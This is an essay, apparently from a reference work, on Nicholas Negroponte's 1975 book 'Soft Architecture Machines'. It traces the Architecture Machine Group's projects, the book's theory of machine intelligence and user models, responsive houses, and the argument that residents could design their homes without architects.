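# Nicholas Negroponte's "Soft Architecture Machines" (1975): design without designers and machine intelligence

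## The 1975 book and how it differs from "The Architecture Machine" of 1970

*Soft Architecture Machines* (1975) is Nicholas Negroponte's second book on computers and architecture. He argues that people could design their own homes with the help of a computer that knew them well, and that the architect is in most cases an unnecessary middleman. The argument draws on a theory of machine intelligence and on experiments that Negroponte's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran between 1968 and 1972. In *The Architecture Machine* (1970), he had wanted much the same computer to be a partner for the architect.

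Negroponte, born in 1943, studied architecture at MIT, joined its faculty in 1966 and later founded the MIT Media Lab, for which he is now better known. With Leon Groisser, who taught structures, he set up the Architecture Machine Group, the laboratory behind both books. The interviewer in Negroponte's *Terms and Conditions* (2019) dates the group to 1967, while the essay *Misfits and architecture machines* gives 1968. According to Vardouli's *Design-for-Empowerment-for-Design* (2012), the group began under the Department of Mechanical Engineering but had its rooms in Architecture. The Graham Foundation in Chicago gave the first money, and the National Science Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency later paid for parts of the work. The historian Molly Wright Steenson notes that the group worked especially closely with MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

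Computer-aided design was then less than ten years old. Vardouli describes how users of Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's 1963 drawing program, drew with a light pen on a seven-inch-square screen and pressed command buttons with the other hand. Many people thought of such systems as drafting aids, but Negroponte wanted a machine that took part in designing.

### Publication and plan

Negroponte finished the text in the summer of 1972 and signed the preface that August on the Greek island of Patmos. He had typed and edited the book on a small computer in the laboratory, and by autumn it was on punched paper tape, ready for automatic typesetting. It was not published until 1975. In an author's note, Negroponte blames most of the delay on automation, especially the computerized typesetting, and admits that he and the publisher share the embarrassment.

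The main argument therefore dates from 1972, although some of the details are later. The introduction mentions the laboratory's computer as it was in 1974. A newspaper cartoon in the third chapter dates from December 1973, one diagram comes from a student's 1974 thesis, and the appendix on hardware goes up to September 1974.

The four chapters progressively reduce the architect's role in design, and each opens with an essay by someone other than Negroponte. Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician (cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things), introduces the first, on machine intelligence. Steven Coons, an early theorist of computer-aided design at MIT, introduces the second, on computer graphics. The second chapter mainly covers HUNCH, the group's set of programs for interpreting freehand sketches. At this stage, a designer still works with the machine.

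In the third chapter, Negroponte proposes a "design amplifier", a machine that adds technical competence to a resident's own intentions. Yona Friedman, a Paris architect who wanted to remove professionals from the design of homes altogether, wrote the chapter's introduction. Vardouli traces the chapter to a research proposal that Negroponte and Groisser wrote for the National Science Foundation in 1971. In the fourth chapter, which Sean Wellesley-Miller introduces, the building becomes the computer and alters itself to suit the people inside. The book ends with an epilogue and three appendices on hardware, programming techniques, and teaching and research.

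Negroponte calls the theme "antiarchitect" and warns against mistaking this for a bias against architecture. Each successive chapter has less evidence behind it. The second describes working programs. In the third, he concedes that the group had worked on the design amplifier only sporadically and "without much success". He presents the fourth as his view of the distant future.

### URBAN5 and the machine that would learn

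Negroponte's first large attempt at a design computer was URBAN5, which he and Groisser began in 1966 with backing from MIT and IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center. Architects communicated with it through drawings and ordinary English, and built up a scheme by adding one piece to another. This approach was in fashion. Moshe Safdie's Habitat, a housing complex of stacked concrete boxes, went up in Montreal in 1967, and Negroponte recalls in Archinect's *Live Blog Mohsen Mostafavi in Conversation with Nicholas Negroponte* that the students of the time "were all moving cubes around".

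As the design grew, URBAN5 checked it against more requirements than a person could keep in mind and was meant to report conflicts at a useful moment. An appendix to the 1975 book divides such requirements into constraints, which are limits such as a floor area of at least 2,000 square feet, and criteria, which are targets such as the lowest possible cost. Programmers tend to turn criteria into constraints because limits are easier to compute with. Negroponte thinks this is a bad habit because the program then discards good solutions that fall slightly outside an arbitrary limit.

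The URBAN5 project lasted two years. Vardouli reports that Negroponte later faulted it for accepting only what the user told it explicitly. It also could not adapt to its user, and *Misfits and architecture machines* adds that Negroponte judged its dialogue too primitive.

In 1969, with the first book nearly complete, Negroponte published *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines*, an article on what should come next: a machine that could learn. He observed that computers already made good clerks and asked why anyone should want one to improve itself and "to be ethical". He answered that most computer-aided design only sped up what designers already did, and since their methods were not working, faster tools could spread bad architecture more widely. Professional designers, he noted, worked on less than 5 percent of the housing built in the United States. He argued that they could not handle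 the largest problems and ignored the small, particular ones, and that a machine that learned might attend to both.

He gave the machine five parts:

- A heuristic mechanism would hold rules of thumb for unfamiliar problems. It would arrive at the architect's office nearly empty and acquire its rules there.
- A rote apparatus would store recurring situations, such as parking, elevators and plumbing, together with responses to them.
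- A conditioning device would turn the most frequent responses into habits, and let a habit fade once it began to fail.
- A reward selector would pick out those actions that pleased a teacher.
- A forgetting mechanism would discard knowledge that new building methods or changed conditions had made obsolete.

The machine would work around the clock for one designer. It could connect by telephone line to a larger "parent machine" for extra computing power, stored information such as zoning laws, and contact with other architects and their machines.

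Most of this was only a plan, and the ethical part was barely planned. Negroponte does not define "ethical" but refers the reader to an essay by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. The reward selector comes closest to giving the word a meaning. He saw that if the selector merely picked what the designer liked, the machine would become the "bootlicker of bad design", so it would probably have to judge the designer's goals as well as the results. He does not explain what standard it would use. He does list the inhabitants, along with the designer, as possible teachers, and this is the only part of the article that anticipates the later book.

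In an experiment under way at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a camera-equipped machine was to look at ten block models, each the solution to a simple design problem, and then produce its own solution to an eleventh. Negroponte expected the result to resemble the first ten and called such a machine more of a mannerist than a student. By the time of the 1975 book, he had seen three of the group's programs imitate the outward features of existing designs. He writes that the results were surprisingly good, but he counts that against the programs because they had copied the products of an architect's intentions without understanding the intentions. A program can easily learn that Frank Lloyd Wright favored long horizontal lines near the ground without learning what he wanted to achieve with them.

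### From the architect's machine to the resident's

*The Architecture Machine* expanded the 1969 plan into a book, with the architect still at the console. Negroponte dedicated it "to the first machine that can appreciate the gesture". In a passage that *Misfits and architecture machines* quotes, he imagines a dialogue between designer and machine so intimate that "mutual persuasion and compromise" would produce ideas neither could reach alone. The human would not decide alone when the machine was relevant, which makes the two near equals. Vardouli notes that the machine was also supposed to look after the rights of individual citizens, so residents were included as people the architect and the machine would take into account.

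In the 1975 book, the resident takes over the architect's role. Negroponte concedes that in 1970 he may have been trying to copy the human architect, and he now wants "a surrogate you", a stand-in for the resident. This changes what he can allow the machine to do. Persuading an architect to change a plan is a discussion between two designers, but a machine that persuades a family to give up a dining room is doing what he accuses architects of doing. Negroponte recognizes this problem and asks whether a machine intelligent enough for a rich conversation would start to impose its own meanings, as a human architect does, but he leaves the question open. He also keeps the older ideal of partnership. The second chapter still takes as its model two professionals who are also good friends, and the "acid test" in the preface is whether he could have the same relation with a machine that he has with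 Groisser.

Negroponte explains why he changed sides more clearly in *Reflections on Computer Aids to Design and Architecture*, an essay collection he edited the same year, than in the book itself. In a passage from the collection that Vardouli reproduces, he reasons that "given that an artificial intelligence is distant", one might consider "removing the architect as opposed to emulating him". He applies this to homes and excludes hospitals and airports. His reasoning seems to be that residents already know what a home should mean to them, so their machine could work with less intelligence than a machine that emulated an architect. In the introduction to *Soft Architecture Machines*, he makes the bolder proposal that computers will perform the architect's primary functions, and perform them best. Much of the book moves between these two claims.

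The group also built a good deal between the two books. History of Information, an online reference site, quotes Negroponte's 1970 warning that most of the machines in the first book "do not exist at this time". The group had bought its first computer in 1968, an Interdata Model 3 with 8K bytes of memory, three displays and a line to a large IBM machine intended for heavy computing. By 1974 it had eight small processors that shared disks, printers and other devices without a central machine controlling them, and the IBM had mostly stopped doing the heavy computing. From this experience Negroponte correctly predicted that large numbers of small, cheap computers would displace time-sharing, in which many people use one big machine at once.

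The hardware had succeeded, but Negroponte was no more confident about the rest of the work. He writes that the group had followed the 1970 forecasts "with an uncanny precision", but admits to "nagging doubts about what constitutes a good experiment". He thinks the group spent too much time on operating systems and graphics and too little on how people design or what intelligence is. He now compares the first book to a child's painting, in which the picture came out right but the theory was crude.

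Negroponte judges URBAN5 most harshly. It had technical competence and tried to raise problems at the right time, which makes it his closest example of a design amplifier. Yet he calls it "the ultimate paternalist". Paternalism in this book means that an expert decides and the residents live with the consequences. URBAN5 served the architect, so it strengthened the person who already made decisions about residents' houses for them. On this account, the remedy would be to give the program to the resident.

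### The string-and-ring machine

The epilogue gives a different diagnosis, in a story that Negroponte thinks he first heard from Seymour Papert, the MIT mathematician and educator. It begins with the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities without visiting any of them twice. For N cities, he counts (N − 1)! possible routes, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N − 1. With fifty cities, that is about 6 × 10⁶². (Negroponte's printed figure, above 3 × 10⁶⁴, is the value for 50! instead.) He then turns to a related problem, finding the shortest path between two given cities on a road map, and tells its history in four eras.

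In the first era, a computer tries every path, which guarantees the best answer but takes an enormous amount of work. In the second, a person looks at the map on a screen and points to a sensible string of cities while the computer adds up the mileage. By adjusting the route and watching the total, the person soon finds a very good path, perhaps the best one. In the third, researchers try to identify what the person contributed and write it down as rules of thumb, such as limiting backtracking to a certain share of the distance, staying within one part of the map, and preferring straight roads. The computer then has only a few hundred or a few thousand paths to examine.

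The fourth era uses no computer. Someone takes a shower-curtain ring for each city and joins the rings with kite string, cutting each piece to a length proportional to the road it represents. To find the shortest path between two cities, they pull those cities' rings apart. The shortest chain of strings between the rings goes taut first, and that chain is the shortest path.

Negroponte thought architecture had gone through the same stages, as far as the third. Its exhaustive searches had proved useless for all but trivial exercises. He placed URBAN5 in the second era, as a model of dividing work between designer and machine according to what each does well, and wrote that "it did not work". The machine did not understand, so it could not help find answers or questions, however many gadgets surrounded it. It could not cope with missing information or context, and it depended entirely on the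 quality of the information it was given. He thought the group's current work "maybe" belonged to the third era, which for architecture meant finding out what the human brings to design and who that human should be.

This diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the charge of paternalism. URBAN5 would have understood no more with a resident at its console than it did with an architect there. Negroponte is more favorable in the last appendix, where he cites URBAN5 as partial proof that dividing the work between person and machine can "dramatically assist" a human designer. Perhaps he means that it was somewhat useful to a professional who could supply everything it lacked. A novice could not have done so, and if that is right, giving the machine to residents makes the problem of understanding more pressing.

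Negroponte closes by saying that maybe there is a string-and-ring machine for architecture, though a few lines earlier he says he does not necessarily believe in one. This hope seems inconsistent with the rest of the book. Strings and rings work without any understanding of roads because someone could state the whole problem in advance as a set of lengths, and Negroponte thinks nobody can do that for a house. The machine in the story also succeeds because the problem changes along the way, from the salesman's tour to the shortest path. Edsger Dijkstra had published a fast, exact method for shortest paths in 1959, but the salesman's tour has no such method, and pulling on the strings does not find it.

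## The theory: why a design machine would need intelligence and a model of its user

Negroponte argues that the design of a house can't be specified in advance, the way a road map can be represented with lengths of string, because it depends on context and some of the information is missing. He concluded from this around 1968 that computer-aided architecture without machine intelligence would do harm, because the machine "would not understand what it was aiding".

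### A house and a bottle opener

Because design depends on context, any rule of design will eventually fail or do damage in some situation if followed blindly. Negroponte uses "context" to mean what lets a hearer give words a meaning, which comes from the hearer's experience and state of mind rather than from the surroundings alone. In an example he borrows from Avery Johnson, a cybernetician whose ideas appear throughout the book, "Get undressed" means one thing in a doctor's office and another in the back seat of a car, but neither place is itself the context. Negroponte's son, at eighteen months, understood "Do you want to brush your teeth?" at half past eight in the morning, when his father stood there in a towel after a shower. The same question would have baffled him at half past eight in the evening, when his father had just come home from work.

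Negroponte disagrees with Jay Forrester about where context is found. Forrester, an MIT engineer, had published a computer model of urban growth and decline in 1969, and he thought such a model should fit New York, Calcutta, West Berlin or a gold rush camp once someone changed its parameters. According to Negroponte, Forrester would add feedback loops and nonlinear relationships until the model was rich enough to cover cultural differences. Negroponte replies that Forrester is looking for context in the signals, when it is in "you or me".

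Later in the chapter, Negroponte makes the more damaging criticism that the model had no suburbs and a fixed area of land, and that Forrester could adjust a single multiplier for jobs until the output agreed with his own view of history. Another modeler could add what Forrester had left out and "prove" the opposite. The model therefore depended on Forrester's judgment, which was not part of the program. Negroponte wanted a machine that had whatever allowed Forrester to choose his parameters.

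Missing information is what a designer has to know but isn't given. Designers find some of it by research and fill in the rest from experience, guesswork and whim. Negroponte wanted machines to have intuition, which the "design methods" researchers of the time wanted to eliminate. He thought machines would have to acquire it over years, as architects do, and would end up differing from one another as much as people do. He suspected that architecture has been an older man's profession because this experience takes so long to accumulate.

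A machine would not need intelligence or a model of its user to design a bottle opener, because almost all the information is available at the start and the tool works as well on foreign beer as on domestic. The design of an airplane, likewise, does not change with the nationality of the passengers. But a house depends on its site, local traditions and what its inhabitants like. The difference is one of degree. A bottle opener works on foreign beer only because foreign brewers use the same cap, so the industry had fixed the context before anyone designed the tool. Builders of mass housing try to do the same when they design for a standard family.

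Neither reason shows that the machine has to supply the judgment, since a person at the console could do so, as users of URBAN5 had to. Negroponte must also assume that a helper who does not understand the work will push it in the wrong direction. That assumption is more convincing when the user is a resident, who may not notice a bad technical suggestion.

### Building knowledge in, or learning it

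Negroponte estimates that in 1968 a person could have read everything in English on artificial intelligence within a month, but that by the time of his writing this took about six months. He divides the field into two approaches.

Researchers who follow the first approach put knowledge into the computer directly, both facts and methods for using them. Negroponte's main example is Marvin Minsky, who worked with Papert at MIT. Minsky held that an intelligent machine did not have to be one that learns to be intelligent. Once people knew how to construct the right kind of description, programs could construct and remember descriptions too, and the problem of learning would "vanish". This approach suits puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit. The ten letters allow 3,628,800 assignments of digits, and a good program uses rules of thumb to avoid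 trying most of them. Success is easy to recognize in such puzzles, and results come quickly.

In architecture, Negroponte finds the same attitude in Christopher Alexander, who broke design into small problems with standard remedies of the form "under condition C, do A, because of problem P." Negroponte objects that this works only if P is small and free of context, because otherwise the outcome depends entirely on how someone interprets C.

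Followers of the other approach try to give the machine both the ability and the desire to learn. They ask how anyone recognizes a gesture or appreciates a joke, given a culture and a history that may go back a lifetime. They cannot cut the world into manageable pieces, because they want to explain the response to the whole. A machine built this way would fumble, make errors and observe itself doing so.

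Negroponte favors learning, but he admits that this line of work "has less credibility today since it has produced very few results". In the preface he says he shares the interest of Johnson and Johnson's collaborator Warren Brodey in "soft robots" but sees "no evidence of progress or even potential". He is also critical of his own laboratory, where every project did badly something that people do well. He doesn't fully answer Minsky's point, either. He is right that a program can do no more than its descriptions allow, but the machine he goes on to propose needs a model of its user, which is itself a description of a person.

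### What would count as understanding

Gordon Pask's introductory essay defines intelligence, which Negroponte says he lacked the rigor to do. For Pask, intelligence is something an outside observer ascribes to a conversation, and only if the conversation shows understanding. It does not belong to either participant alone, so it is a mistake to ask whether the machine is intelligent by itself.

For Pask, understanding a topic requires a concept, which is a procedure for bringing something about, and a memory, which is a procedure for reproducing the concept. An observer can look for both in the participants' questions and answers. Suppose participants A and B are discussing how to design a kitchen that gets the morning sun (the example is not Pask's). B asks A to explain how to do it. A's answer has to match some explanation that B could have given, and A must have been able to ask B the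 same question. Then B asks how A knows this, or is coming to know it, and the same two conditions apply. Someone who had only memorized "put the kitchen on the east side" could answer the first question but would have trouble with the second. If the answers match only at the end of the exchange, Pask says A has been learning.

He describes his setup as similar but not identical to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Pask had already built some of this in CASTE, an electromechanical apparatus that played the teacher in conversations with students. He thought that with minor additions the Architecture Machine could play codesigner to a designer.

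To make the test work, however, Pask has to limit the conversation severely. The participants agree in advance on a restricted language and a set of topics, and they talk across an interface where the observer can record everything. Context matters least under these conditions. A few pages later, Negroponte blames the poor state of language research partly on studying conversation from an external observer's standpoint. Johnson, in *Dialogue and the Exploration of Context* (1970), goes further, arguing that nobody can fully know what is meant in a dialogue without taking part in it. He and John Kotelly had already proposed a different test in *Is This Machine Intelligent?* (1967). They also treat intelligence as a quality of outward behavior, whatever the machinery inside, but their examiner has to join the conversation. The machine passes if it can understand a joke, which depends on an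 unexpected shift of context.

Johnson also devised a scale of dialogue, which Negroponte reprints. It orders conversations by the distance, in time or space, between the speakers and what they are communicating about. The scale starts at the near end with lovers, whose subject is each other, followed by people handling the same object, such as a parent and child with a toy, and then people who affect a common environment from a little way off. The blackboard and the light pen are farther out, and represent things without pushing back on the hand. The scale ends with telegrams and contracts, which rely entirely on symbols.

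Negroponte thinks computer scientists stay at the far end because they can define everything there beforehand. He places buildings near the middle, so that what people do in a house and what it means to them matter more than the physical building. This description is attractive but gave him little help in building anything. Johnson wanted to start from the near end, with devices such as a hospital bed that moves with its patient. He writes in capital letters that he does "NOT KNOW HOW" to reach the two farthest positions that way, and gives computer graphics for architects as an example of one of them.

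### Three models of the user

Negroponte wanted a machine that could correctly infer what its user left unsaid, as friends who design together do for each other. He argues that the machine has to know something about the world to infer what a statement means, and something about the speaker to infer what the speaker intended. With Pask's help, his group concluded that the machine needs three models, which they described in a 1972 paper on HUNCH, the sketch-recognition system.

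The machine begins with a model of its user's habits, including how the user draws, and attitudes toward architecture. It uses this model to predict what the user will do and to fill in what the user leaves out. In principle, the machine can check the model simply by comparing the intention it anticipated with the user's actual intention, whether that becomes clear a millisecond or a year later. At first the machine should say nothing and only gather evidence. Later it starts to guess, and some guesses will be wrong.

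Negroponte thinks that trying to make the machine's model of its user fail-safe is "the wrong attitude". The machine would get to know its user the way people get to know each other, first making no predictions and then making wrong ones. If it never guessed, it would never find out where its model was mistaken. When it is unsure, it can ask, "Do you mean ...?"

The machine also needs a model of your model of it, because people leave unsaid only what they expect the other party to understand. In Negroponte's example, a computer that correctly assumes you meant "door within the wall" can also infer that you assumed it would. To extend the example, suppose you sketch a wall and ask for a door without saying where it goes. The machine puts the door in the wall, and you carry on drawing. It has now learned something about doors, and also that you trust it to place them. If you later specify exactly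 where a door should go, that is a sign that you want something unusual. This model can grow only from correct guesses, because a wrong guess gives the machine no evidence that you expected it to understand.

The last model is the machine's model of your model of its model of you. Negroponte admits that this may look "overly circuitous", but he believes that what I think you think I think of you can matter more in a relationship than what I think of you. In the example, you may believe that the machine expects you always to want doors in the middle of the wall. You will then mention the position only when you want a door somewhere else, and a machine that models this belief can interpret your silence as a request for the middle.

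He offers a check for this level too. He says that when the third model is almost a copy of the first, the machine can be said to know you, and the two of you have reached a state of confidence and trust. This does not follow, because a match means only that the machine models you as aware of how it models you. Its model of you may still be wrong, just as everyone in an office may know that the boss thinks a colleague is lazy when the colleague is not. Agreement between the models is evidence that the machine is transparent to its user, which is worth having, but the accuracy of the first model needs a separate test.

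That test is weaker when the machine also makes suggestions. If the machine predicts that a user will want a small kitchen and proposes one, and the user gives in, it will count the prediction as a success and its second model will grow as well. The machine can learn from its errors only if the user objects. Yona Friedman doubted, for other reasons, that a machine could learn to model a person at all.

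### The house that knows its residents

In the last chapter, the house itself needs all three models. Negroponte distinguishes a responsive building, which changes on its own, from one whose users move the walls or draw the curtains. The idea came from the psychiatrist Brodey and his colleague Johnson, who had met at MIT through Warren McCulloch. *Ecology Tool & Toy* (1971) recounts how they set up their Environmental Ecology Laboratory on a wharf in Boston.

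Brodey, in *Soft Architecture* (1967), distinguishes complicated environments, which are collections of simple devices, from complex ones. He had visited an expensively automated home in which the ring of the telephone changed the television channel, and a friend's car locked its doors when other headlights approached. Even the Apollo spacecraft was only complicated in his view, since it survived failures by switching in spare parts. A complex environment would organize itself, and the best kind would also develop new purposes along with the people in it. Brodey said that nobody knew how to build one. Johnson argued against the conventional house in a parable, *The Three Little Pigs Revisited* (1971), in which a voice recommends brick because it is solid and unchangeable and cuts you off from the outdoors.

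Negroponte thinks it is wrong to compare a responsive house to a thermostat, although most people would explain it that way and the computer-aided design researcher Charles Eastman had worked out the comparison at length. A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heat on or off. It cannot revise the setting, and it takes no account of its own past responses. A feedback loop of this kind is enough to hold a room at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and 50 percent humidity. Keeping the room "comfortable" also means deciding when temperature matters and when it hardly does, for instance if someone is ill. To support the good life as each resident understands it, the house needs a model of that resident.

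Negroponte starts with elevators. An elevator without buttons could run to a timetable, like a bus, based on a study of the building's traffic, but this would work only until the traffic changed. Buttons let the elevator respond to actual calls, but a full car will still stop for people who cannot get in. A weight sensor in the floor solves this by making the elevator ignore further calls above a certain load until someone gets out. Negroponte notes that such elevators existed and calls the rule a small model of appropriate behavior. He then supposes that a full car is going down, one passenger wants the fifth floor, and two people are waiting there. A better elevator would notice the problem and ask the two to decide who gets in. He extrapolates to an elevator that is courteous or funny, or one that gives influential passengers faster service.

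The early steps show very well how a machine can do better by sensing more and storing a little, but not that it needs to know anyone. Even on the fifth floor, the elevator only has to count people and destinations. Negroponte introduces the user model with the jokes and the favoritism, which he reaches by saying that it is "possible to extrapolate".

Negroponte compares the house to a family with a new member. When he asks his wife to put the "whatchamacallit youknowwhere", she knows what he means because she knows him, what the weather is like, and whether they are going out to dinner. A house would need something similar, which Pask called a "you-sensor". The group's attempt at one was GREET, a doorway meant to recognize whoever walked through it.

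Negroponte has much more trouble saying what the house would do with this knowledge. He ridicules Brodey's room that turns redder as the occupant's heart speeds up, comparing such ideas to second-rate light shows. This is a little unfair, because Brodey had proposed the room as an experiment. He wanted to connect a person's pulse, breathing and movements to the light, air and sound, and see whether the person could find a pattern in the result and learn to keep it stable. Negroponte's most convincing examples are a television that recommends and records programs, a news service that selects by interest, and a household robot. He concedes that none of these is architecture.

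Negroponte is more open than Brodey about the dangers. He warns that recognizing people at doorways could lead to "jamb-snooping", and says nobody wants a "genius-house" that invades privacy, nags, belittles and bullies. He also doubts that people would want responsive homes at all. Sense of Rebellion, an online archive of Brodey's and Johnson's work, notes that the architectural historian Sibyl Moholy-Nagy compared Brodey's intelligent systems to the Gestapo and the CIA.

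Negroponte suggests no safeguard beyond caution and says that the right balance will vary from family to family. The difficulty follows from his theory, because the house can fill in what residents leave unsaid only by watching them closely, and the better it knows them, the more easily it can pressure them. A machine can also pressure people it hardly knows. ARCHIT, a program by Huck Rorick, asked a user who did the cooking, proposed combining the kitchen and dining area so that "Carol" would not be isolated, and within a few questions got the user to agree that the family needed no formal dining room. Negroponte tells readers they should be appalled. His remedy is for the machine to ask fewer leading questions and infer more from how people live, which would reduce the pressure on them but increase the surveillance.

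### Does the machine need a body?

Negroponte asks whether an educated porpoise could understand *Gone with the Wind*, and whether an intelligent computer would have to be about six feet tall with two arms and two eyes. He answers that a machine does need a body and experiences like his own to share in what people call intelligent behavior, though he grants that the idea seems absurd.

His reasons support a weaker claim. A machine with sensors could take in things that a verbal description would distort, and could look for information without waiting for a designer to supply it. It could also consult the world directly, which may take fewer resources than storing a detailed model. These are reasons to give it cameras and touch sensors. His best reason is that people understand much of design through metaphors that draw on what they have felt and handled. Johnson makes a related argument in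 *The Active Self Organising Interface* (1969): a processor that only receives sense data has information about being touched but not about grasping, so it cannot form a context of its own. But a machine could grasp things without hands like ours, and Johnson's own examples were beds and car seats.

The claim also creates a problem for the rest of the book. If Negroponte is right about bodies, the responsive house could never be intelligent, because its body is not like ours. He partly recognizes this when he wonders whether he could laugh at its jokes. Pask's definition requires no particular body, because he describes a mind as able to run in several bodies or share one with other minds.

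Large language models have since made the strong version of the claim very hard to defend. They learned mostly from text, and they can explain a joke or tell the doctor's "get undressed" from the lover's. Text is much less help with the other half of the theory, the model of the user, because published writing doesn't record what a particular resident leaves unsaid. Negroponte still held to that half twenty years later, in *Being Digital* (1995). In a passage that Elon University reproduces, he compares a software agent to a real estate agent, who learns a client's taste from how well each house suits it. He writes that a questionnaire or a "fixed profile" would not be enough, because the agent has to go on learning. Several companies' chatbots now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. By his standard these notes are a profile, and they become a user model only if the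 chatbot makes predictions from them and corrects them when the predictions are wrong.

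## The argument that residents can be their own architects, and its critics

A machine that understood its user could work for an architect as easily as for a family. Negroponte has separate reasons for giving it to the family, and they concern who should decide what a home is like. His argument, in the third chapter, comes to this:

1. Housing suits its residents badly because outsiders design it.
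2. Residents know what they want from a home, or can learn it.
3. An architect who acts on their behalf will impose values, distort what they say and bear none of the consequences.
4. Residents lack technical competence, but a machine could supply as much of it as a house requires.

A resident with such a machine would therefore not need an architect. Negroponte claims this only for housing, which he says makes up 85 percent of the built environment.

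To support the claim about competence, Negroponte places houses somewhere between cars and clothes. Few people know enough about engines to design a car, while nearly anyone could make clothes, which need only simple tools and manageable materials. But most people are content to choose among the cars on sale, and most who can sew still buy their clothes because shops offer so many kinds. He remarks that any city offers less variety in houses than the most meager haberdasher does in clothing. The comparison may therefore support a wider choice of houses at least as well as it supports designing one's own. Negroponte asks what advantage designing has over choosing, and whether people would want to design their homes, but he answers neither question.

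### The case against the architect

Negroponte includes himself in his complaint that architects impose their values. He left architecture school believing that five years of training had taught him how other people ought to live, and he remembers a professor telling him that any building he designed should make a profound symbolic comment. In the book, he asks whether anyone can be an expert in goals, or only in means. He thinks architects impose their values mostly through good intentions, such as wanting a plan to be orderly and comprehensive.

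An architect also has to translate what people say into a building, and can get it wrong. Negroponte illustrates this with cartoons. Mr. Wright explains his idea to a builder, who misunderstands it, and Mr. Wright ends up climbing through a window to reach his garden. An architect with too many clients to listen to replaces all their ideas with his own. But Mr. Smith builds his own idea himself and still makes a mistake, which he discovers only when he uses the house. So some of the error comes from turning an idea into a building, whoever does it. Negroponte also wonders how much of an architect's distortion is beneficial, since it may give people goals they would never have thought of.

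The complaint about risk came from Yona Friedman. In a foreword that Vardouli quotes, Negroponte recalls first meeting Friedman in 1964 and says that Friedman's case rested partly on who suffers from bad design. The argument was that an architect never has to live in the house, is judged by colleagues on other criteria, and goes unpunished, "as innocent as the author of a bad novel". A machine doesn't have to live in the house either, so the complaint applies equally to any architecture machine that makes decisions.

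Negroponte had pointed out in 1969 that professional designers worked on very little American housing, yet all of these complaints rest on the assumption that an architect stands between residents and their homes. The 1975 chapter also includes diagrams by the Dutch architect N. J. Habraken in which the future residents of mass housing have no contact with the architect, who takes the commission from another specialist. For most people, developers, lenders and public authorities presumably made the important decisions, and removing the architect would leave those groups in place.

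By 1972 many architects agreed that residents should participate in design, and Negroponte sorts their proposals by how much the professional gives up. Some architects would survey future residents, analyze the answers and then design the building, remaining the final judges. Advocacy planning, a movement usually traced to a 1965 article by Paul Davidoff, put professionals to work for neighborhood groups, whose case they pressed with the authorities. Negroponte dismisses both approaches as timid because they keep an expert in charge, whom he calls, borrowing a phrase, a "soft cop." He accepts only Friedman's proposal that each person should become his own architect. Friedman compared architects to the public letter writers of an illiterate society, who have so many clients that they fall back on standard letters, a problem remedied by teaching people to write.

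This dismissal of advocacy planning is too quick. Advocates dealt with renewal plans and political influence, and a family with an excellent design machine still has no say in whether the city demolishes its street. Guy Weinzapfel, who managed the laboratory's later project on participation, told Vardouli that Negroponte took no interest in social politics but cared deeply about "the politics of computers".

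### What the Greek islands could teach

Negroponte's evidence that people can design their own homes comes from much-admired towns such as Mykonos, Positano and Mojácar, which their inhabitants built without architects. He had lived on an Aegean island, and he told Vardouli that Bernard Rudofsky's 1964 exhibition *Architecture without Architects*, at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, was a major influence.

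These towns look unified although nobody planned them. Each household added a room here or a path there, but all worked under the same conditions. Where timber was scarce, people roofed their rooms with masonry domes. They kept their houses white against the heat, made streets crooked to break the wind, and followed some traditions whose original reason had disappeared. Negroponte doubts that an industrial society could get the same result by decree, such as a law requiring everyone to use brick. He assumes that a flexible building technology and a good information system would replace these shared conditions, which he admits is a big assumption.

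He draws two practical lessons from the islands. Rooms there are about the same size and rarely have names, so a family may sleep where it eats and cook in more than one place. Houses also grow and shrink, since a family can divide its house for a daughter's dowry or pass a room to the neighbors by sealing one doorway and opening another. He notes that Americans instead sell the house and buy a different one.

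In Negroponte's experience, the islanders were unanimously dissatisfied with their architecture and dreamed of glass slabs. He thinks television, magazines and rich tourists may explain some of this, but he puts more weight on how similar the islanders' lives were. People with few choices and nearly the same experiences could build well together without help, he argues, whereas people in industrial societies differ so much that they need a machine. He may be right, but the dissatisfaction also counts against his first premise, because the islanders had all the control over their houses that he wanted for Americans and still did not like the results.

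### The design amplifier

Negroponte proposes a machine for residents called the design amplifier. He says the resident has the "talent", because only the resident can judge whether the design is good, and the machine has the "competence" to check things like heat and structural loads. He regards these checks as simple computing and thinks the difficult part is deciding when the machine should bring up a problem.

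In practice the division would be less clear. Suppose a resident wants a large west window for the sunsets, and the machine calculates that the room will overheat. The resident could shrink the window, add an awning or put up with the heat. But the machine must choose which remedies to show and in what order, and someone with no training will probably consider only the remedies it shows.

Negroponte looks to LOGO, the programming language that Seymour Papert and his colleagues developed for children, as a model for how resident and machine should work together. In most computer-aided teaching of the time, the computer drilled the child in arithmetic. With LOGO, a child of six or seven teaches the computer, for example by writing instructions that make a "turtle", a small robot or a marker on a screen, draw a polygon as it moves. If the turtle draws something else, the child looks for the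 bug and tries again, and so learns something about learning. Negroponte imagines a "designland" where adults would learn design the same way, by playing with it.

LOGO is an awkward model for what Negroponte wanted, though. A child can see a mistake in the turtle's movements within seconds, while Mr. Smith had to use his house to find his, so a designland would need a way to show people what it would be like to live in a plan. In LOGO, the learning is also done by the child, and the computer needs no model of the child.

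### Two loops

Negroponte took the layout of the whole system from Friedman's description of an imaginary machine called the FLATWRITER. As Vardouli explains it, Friedman represents a home as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point stands for an enclosed space and each line for access between two spaces, while labels mark differences in use or form. The machine lists every possible arrangement for a given number of spaces, and the resident chooses one with a special keyboard. The resident then enters how often he uses each room, and the machine multiplies these figures by the distances between rooms to estimate the "effort" of living there. In a simplified case, if someone walks twelve times a day from the bedroom to a kitchen three doors away, the effort is 36 units. Moving the kitchen next door to the bedroom reduces this to 12.

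This private loop involves only the resident and the machine. In the outer loop, the FLATWRITER warns the neighbors if the plan would affect their light, air or access. If there is no conflict, the resident gets a building permit at once.

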